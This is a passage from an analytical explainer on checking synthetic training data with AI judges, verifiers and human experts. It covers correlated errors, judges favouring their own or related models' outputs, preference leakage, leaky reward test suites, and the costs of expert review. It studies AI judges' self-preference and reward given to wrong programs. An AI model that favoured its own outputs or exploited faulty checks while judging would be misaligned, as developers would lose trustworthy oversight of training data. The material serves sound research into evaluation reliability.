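Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

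Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

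When small models labelled training data for larger ones, the larger ones also gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar. These findings are correlations, and nobody has found a way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

Newer judges show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of two Gemini judges (0.40). The average correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. The frontier judges were more accurate, but their mistakes overlapped more. The study did not find the cause.

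These correlations can be put into the opening example. Suppose a model and its judge would each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, and the judge misses an error whenever it would have made it too. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the judge misses a share

0.1 + 0.9ρ

of the model's errors. That is 10% if the errors are independent, 16% if ρ is 0.07 and 48% if ρ is 0.42. The errors left among all items are then 1%, 1.6% and 4.8%. The measured correlations are between pairs of judges, not between a judge and the model it judges, so this is only a rough guide.

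### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer its own writing, whether or not it is correct. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model compared its own news summaries with those written by the other models and by people. Two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than the 100% expected if both judged quality in the same way. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Models fine-tuned to recognise their own work better also preferred it more strongly.

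Sometimes a model prefers its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with known answers and found that strong models were mostly right when they chose their own. But strong models were also more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answer when it was wrong, which is the case that matters for error propagation.

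*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier tests counted uncertainty as favouritism. A judge that can't answer a question may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. After the researchers allowed for this, about half of the self-preference results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. The error enters the training data either way, but its cause affects the remedy. Replacing the judge should remove favouritism, but a new judge that can't answer the question either will also guess.

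Later models still show the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks that combine images and text. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Judges built on Qwen models also tended to favour one another.

### Preference leakage

Changing the judge may not be enough if the model has learned from the old judge's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

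The score measures how much better a student model does when its own teacher is the judge. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it averaged 23.6%. If the two students were otherwise evenly matched, each would win about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. The table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

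| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to successive generations. A large model trained one Mistral student, which generated the training data for another. As a judge, the large model favoured the second student nearly as much as the first.

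Much of the judges' preference for their students' answers seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise those answers, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, so it probably spreads habits of expression more than wrong facts.

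The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It compares the two judges only with each other, so a result near zero could mean either that neither was biased or that both favoured the same style.

### When checking is no easier than answering

A judge with the same training as the model can still catch errors if it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a is the model's accuracy, and φ and ψ are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge keeps, then

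gap = aφ/(aφ + (1 − a)ψ) − a

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct (a), and the judge keeps 90% of the correct answers (φ) and 30% of the wrong ones (ψ). Two-thirds of the kept answers are then correct, so the gap between their accuracy and that of all the answers is about 27 percentage points. If the judge also keeps 90% of the wrong answers, the gap is zero, however many answers it reviews.

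Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and judge them. On the short factual questions of Natural Questions, the gap between how well Qwen2 models judged answers and how well they wrote them stayed below one point. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly but was hardly any better at recognising correct answers, because a model mostly has to know a fact already to check it.

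The gap also disappeared on some tasks that are easy to check. Qwen2 72B got 9% of 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles right, and about 26% of the solutions it kept were right. The smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing, even though a short program can check a finished grid, so an easy check helps only if the judge can carry it out.

When Song and colleagues used different models as writer and judge, stronger judges produced bigger gaps, and stronger writers produced smaller ones because their mistakes are harder to spot. If the writer improves with each generation and the judge stays the same, the judge will catch fewer of the writer's mistakes.

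Song and colleagues improved judging and answering together by putting Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters through repeated rounds of judging and retraining on school mathematics. The gap between the two abilities fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models got more answers right on the first attempt, but they became less likely to get at least one right in many attempts. The judge may have been discarding rare correct answers that it couldn't confirm, which would move the model towards the judge's own mistakes.

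These models are old, and newer ones are much better at mathematics, so the results on sudoku and school mathematics are less relevant now than the result on factual questions.

### Higher scores and narrower abilities

Giving the judge an answer key wouldn't solve every problem. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for several rounds on their own answers, which were checked against known answers. The models' scores generally rose, then levelled off after four or five rounds. Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics rose from 61.8% to a best of 72.8%.

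Wu and colleagues then looked at what else had changed in Mistral 7B and found that other abilities had got worse while its benchmark scores rose, a pattern they call self-improvement reversal.

- With up to 64 attempts, the early model could solve nearly all the problems that only the later models had solved on the first attempt. Training had mostly made it better at choosing answers it could already produce. (On the multiple-choice questions, that many attempts would often hit the right option by luck.)
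- The model's answers became less varied with each round, in their wording, their meaning and the equations they used.
- After training on school mathematics, the researchers tested the model on algebra problems from a harder benchmark. Repeated fine-tuning made its results worse. DPO improved them overall, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

Bias in the judge can't explain these losses, because the researchers checked the final answers against known correct answers. A developer who watched only the benchmark score would miss the losses.

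### Other judges and larger panels

The usual advice is to choose a judge from another model family, which reduces favouritism more than it reduces shared errors. Preference leakage fell from 23.6% to 2.8% as the judge became less related to the writer. But after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy on the 71-model leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging, but acknowledges that the bias may persist because different families train on overlapping text.

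A judge that is less similar to the model can be useful even if it is less accurate. For the earlier model that is wrong on 10% of items, an equally accurate frontier judge with an error correlation of 0.42 would miss 48% of the model's errors and reject about 6% of its correct answers. A weaker judge that is wrong on 25% of items, with a correlation of 0.07, would miss only about 34% of the errors but reject 24% of the correct answers. The weaker judge might be the better choice when more answers are easy to generate, as long as the answers it rejects aren't mostly rare cases.

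Experiments on using a second model to catch errors have had mixed results. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model helped identify wrong answers in school mathematics when it was much more accurate than the first. When the two were about equally accurate, the first model's own uncertainty was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

Panels of several judges run into the same problem. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

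n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to label products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was therefore worth about 2.6 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise that above 1/0.36, or 2.8. Two judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

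*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar figure, with nine judges from seven model families worth between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. Adding more than five judges made almost no difference, and unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

Mixing in another kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two types brought only small gains. Some of these "errors" may have been disagreements with the human raters' unstated conventions rather than a result of shared training, but the data couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

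### Tools and human labels

Tools are more independent, because a program that runs code doesn't get its results from the model's training text. An answer key has the same advantage, which is why it improved ChatGPT's judgements in Tencent's experiment. But tests lose this independence if the model writes them itself, as Llama 3 did.

Executable checks also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* repeated its analysis of faulty test suites with a third model family and found that about 63% of the reward given in error went to programs confirmed to be wrong, though it audited this result less thoroughly than its other results.

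Specialised judges show how much the choice of checker can matter. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. In a different test, a reward model built for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If a model is wrong on 10% of items, the verifier would let through errors on 3.4% of all items at these rates, and the reward model on 0.2%. But the wrong answers in the second test were deliberately corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

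Developers can also use a small set of human labels to correct a judge's bias. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 judge human-labelled comparisons that included answers from models trained on its outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured these models than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Adjusting the scores using a separate labelled set reduced the difference from 17.8 points to 7.3. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6, and a warning in the prompt about the bias didn't help.

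An adjustment like this corrects the judge's average bias. It doesn't identify which treaty date is wrong, so it can't catch errors that the judge and the model share, but developers can use human labels to estimate how common those errors are. With 20 of the model's wrong answers, a developer can easily distinguish a judge that misses 20% of them from one that misses 80%. Measuring a 20% miss rate to within about 8 percentage points takes around 100 wrong answers, which means labeling about 1,000 randomly chosen items if the model is wrong 10% of the time.

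Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge separately. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) supports this with tests on three model families. With Llama 3 8B, the paper's method accurately estimated how often the verifier accepted wrong answers but greatly underestimated how often it rejected correct ones. With Mistral 7B, the main problem was instead that the verifier accepted about 71% of wrong answers.

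## What checking costs at scale

Testing a judge takes about a thousand human-labelled items for each model it checks, which most developers can afford. Checking the training data costs far more, because each generation can add millions of answers.

### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated label prices in 2023 for comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label came to $0.67. For an AI label, they used GPT-4's prices:

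2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06)/1,000 ≈ $0.06

The judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. The cost doubled because the researchers asked the judge about each pair of summaries twice, swapping their order. Without the swap, some labels would have depended only on which summary came first. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling.

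Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs under $0.01. A human label therefore costs at least 100 times as much as an AI one, compared with about 11 times in the earlier estimate. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they don't show that human labels have become more expensive. Lambert gives GPT-4o as an example of an AI judge, and a model that reasons at length before each verdict would cost more.

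The gap also depends on how many comparisons a developer wants. At Tencent, Li and colleagues collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 pairs. Labelling all the pairs with GPT-3.5 cost ¥0.32 per prompt, and they estimated that using three people per pair would cost about ¥150, although their own price of ¥6.3 per pair would make it ¥227. A person who ranked the nine answers would need at most 19 comparisons, provided their choices were consistent.

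Buying more AI judgements of the same item may not help. Lee and colleagues had the judge write 16 separate explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. At GPT-4's prices, this would have cost about $0.91 per pair, more than the human label.

### What experts earn and developers spend

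Checking a diagnosis or a proof requires someone qualified, and several large developers find such people through the same company, Mercor. It recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

According to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Business Insider reporting, Mercor was paying its more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day in February 2026, at rates of up to $100 an hour. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, so most were either working very little or earning much less than the top rate.

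Developers pay more for experts' work than the experts receive. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a Mercor financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of total revenue went to contractors. If that two-thirds share applies to every job, a developer pays about $150 an hour for an expert who earns $100.

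Those developers therefore spent around $560 million with one vendor in six months, although some of it paid for evaluating models rather than training them. However, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an older projection, apparently from 2024, in which OpenAI's annual spending on training data falls from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The projection covers all kinds of data, so it is weak evidence about spending on human checking in particular.

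Mercor expects demand for experts to keep growing. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that better models need more specialised human knowledge. He was announcing a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion, so he was promoting the company as well as forecasting demand. Still, the revenue figures show that cheap AI labels haven't yet ended that demand.

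### One million answers

The table shows what it would cost to check a million new answers in each generation. The AI and human label prices come from Lambert. The expert figures assume 15 minutes per answer at $100 an hour.

| Check | Cost per answer | One generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI preference label | Under $0.01 | Under $10,000 | Under $100,000 |
| Human preference label | $1 to $10 | $1 million to $10 million | $10 million to $100 million |
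| Expert review | $25 | $25 million | $250 million |

Including Mercor's share, the expert review for each generation would cost about $37.5 million and take 250,000 hours, or just over 1,000 experts working full-time for six weeks. The experts' pay alone would equal about 17 days of Mercor's payments to all its contractors in February.

A large developer could afford expert review of a million answers, but training sets can be much larger. Lambert puts the open fine-tuning dataset for Tülu 3 at over a million samples and about 500 million tokens. Motif 3's training data came to about 12.5 trillion tokens. If 1% of a corpus that size were synthetic and split into answers of 500 tokens, expert review would cost $6.25 billion and take 62.5 million hours. At that scale, people can check only a small sample.

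Fifteen minutes may also be too short. OpenThoughts 3, a dataset of worked reasoning, has over a million samples and around 10 billion tokens, so a typical sample is several thousand words long. An expert could take half an hour to read one carefully, not counting the time needed to check it.

Partial checking costs less, but its effect on later generations depends on how much developers check. In the earlier example, each generation corrupted 2% of the facts that were still correct. Suppose that in every generation experts check a random share of a million facts and fix 80% of the errors they see, and that the next model learns every correction.

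| Share checked per generation | Cost per generation | Share of facts correct in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250,000 | 29% |
| 5% | $1.25 million | 67% |
| 25% | $6.25 million | 91% |
| 100% | $25 million | 98% |

The first few million dollars do most of the good. Going from 25% to 100% quadruples the bill and adds only seven points.

Developers can avoid paying to check the same facts repeatedly by keeping the checked versions in every later training set. They could then review all one million facts once, for $25 million, and afterwards pay only to check new or changed facts. However, any errors the experts missed would also stay in the data, so a second review might still be worthwhile.

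This is harder with preference labels, which work best when the answers come from the current family of models. Lambert notes in his chapter on preference data that human-written demonstrations don't have this restriction. A written correction may therefore be a better buy than a ranking for stopping errors over many generations, even if it costs several times as much.

### Measuring errors without removing them

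Estimating the error rate is much cheaper than correcting the errors. The number of random checks needed is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 3,000. At $25 a check, that comes to $75,000. The number hardly changes whether the dataset has a million items or a billion.

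The experts should find about 60 errors in the sample. If the full dataset has a million items, it contains about 20,000 errors, and fixing those 60 leaves about 19,940. The audit is useful only if developers act on it, for instance by rejecting a bad batch or replacing a biased judge before the next round.

An audit will also underestimate the error rate if the reviewers miss errors. If experts catch 70% of errors, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.4%, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise but no less biased. Developers can correct for this by planting known errors among the items, as long as the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

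Small changes between generations are easy to miss. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, two audits of 3,000 items would have about a 70% chance of showing a statistically significant increase. The same audits would be very unlikely to detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%, although a rise of that size each time would double the error rate within ten generations.

An overall figure can also hide a problem in one subject. Measuring each of ten subjects to the same precision takes about 30,000 checks and $750,000. Even then, a sample can miss rare cases. If 3 in 10,000 case notes describe a particular disease, a random sample of 3,000 notes has a 41% chance of including none of them.

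### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $1 million to find errors in a million answers, of which 20,000 are wrong. An expert check costs $25 per answer and catches 70% of errors. An AI reviewer can first read all the answers for a total of $10,000, and it wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. These rates are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that different reviewers miss errors independently.

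| Use of the $1 million | Errors found |
|---|---|
| One expert on each of 40,000 random answers | 560 |
| Three experts on each of 13,333 random answers | 259 |
| One expert on each of 39,600 flagged answers, if the AI reviewer catches 80% of errors | About 6,800 |
| The same, if the AI reviewer catches 20% of errors | About 2,100 |

Experts find far more errors by checking the answers an AI reviewer flags than by checking at random, even when the reviewer is poor. But if they check only those answers, they never see the errors the reviewer misses, so some random checks of unflagged answers are still worth paying for.

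The developer could also delete every flagged answer without asking an expert. With the better AI reviewer, this would remove 16,000 errors for $10,000 and cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.4%. It would also discard 49,000 correct answers, possibly including most of those about rare cases. Experts might therefore be more useful for finding correct answers among the unusual ones flagged than for confirming that the other flagged answers are wrong.

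**High-stakes items.** Some errors do much more harm than others, so the number found isn't always the right measure. A rough guide to the value of a check is

p · d · h / c

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, d is the chance that the checker catches the error, h is the harm it would do and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a drug dose has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes a $25 check, while a film's release date has a 10% chance and takes a $1 check. If the checkers are equally good, the dose should come first once an error in it would do more than 250 times as much harm. Harm is hard to estimate, however, and this approach leaves ordinary facts unchecked, including those that later models repeat most often.

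**Several raters.** In the table, paying three experts to check each item finds fewer errors than paying one, because the same budget covers a third as many answers. It makes more sense for an answer key or a test set, where one wrong label can affect many later decisions. Developers can get the same majority verdict for less by calling in the third rater only when the first two disagree. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this takes an average of 2.42 ratings per item instead of 3. Neither method catches a mistake that all the raters share.

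**Reusable tests and rubrics.** A rubric that takes an expert an hour to write costs $100, the same as reviewing four answers. If a developer uses it to grade 30 answers in each of ten generations, it costs about $0.33 per grading, plus the cost of the AI judge. Any mistakes in a test or rubric are reused too. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many faulty tests that experts had already approved. Having a second expert check each rubric would double the initial cost but add only about $0.33 per grading.

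Tencent's experiment is a measured example of this kind of saving. Giving the AI judge standard answers raised the labelling cost from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt and its overall accuracy from 59% to 68%. The whole gain came from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while accuracy on a group of other tasks, including summaries and reading comprehension, stayed at 57%. These costs don't include writing the standard answers, which many public datasets already provide.

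Labelling a million pairs with AI and sending the least certain 5% to people at $5 per pair would cost about $260,000, compared with $5 million for human labels throughout. This would save about 95% on labels, but the resulting model might not be as good. Lee and colleagues gained nothing by adding AI labels to a full set of human ones. They suggested trying far more AI labels than human ones, but left this for later work.

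The measured savings are mostly in the price of a label. These experiments didn't measure what it costs to keep the error rate below a given level over several generations, which developers need to know if they want to limit error propagation.

### Delay, supply and working conditions

Developers can't always get human labels quickly, even if they pay for them. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. Developers have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks in advance. They often discard much of the early data while they and the vendor settle the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If a quarter of the labels are unusable, each usable label effectively costs a third more.

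Developers may also have to keep collecting labels on a model's answers until the labeling contract ends, even if the model changes faster than expected or they lose confidence in it. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use to train a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

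New developers have a harder time hiring people through vendors because vendors can organise only so many people and favour large or well-known customers. Competition for these people may increase. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking customers there, including Chinese model developers.

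It is hard to tell how many qualified people are available. Foody claims that over five million experts in Mercor's network are being paid to train models. But two-thirds of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $410 million, which would be only $82 each, so most of them presumably do little or no paid work. A large network also doesn't guarantee enough specialists in any one field, and the number of people who can check a model's hardest answers should shrink as the model improves.

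Developers that rely on the same vendor share its risks. Dina reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach in the spring. 茄子, citing Wired, describes the loss as a suspension that was still in place in July. Shared raters could also pass the same mistaken habits to models from different companies, which would make those models less useful for checking one another.

In a Business Insider survey reported by Мінфін, more than 60 data labellers around the world said the work could bring in thousands of dollars a month but was often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes distressing. People doing such work under time pressure have good reason to skim or ask a chatbot for the answer. Paying for more time per item and rotating people off distressing material would make each label more expensive, but could make the labels more reliable.
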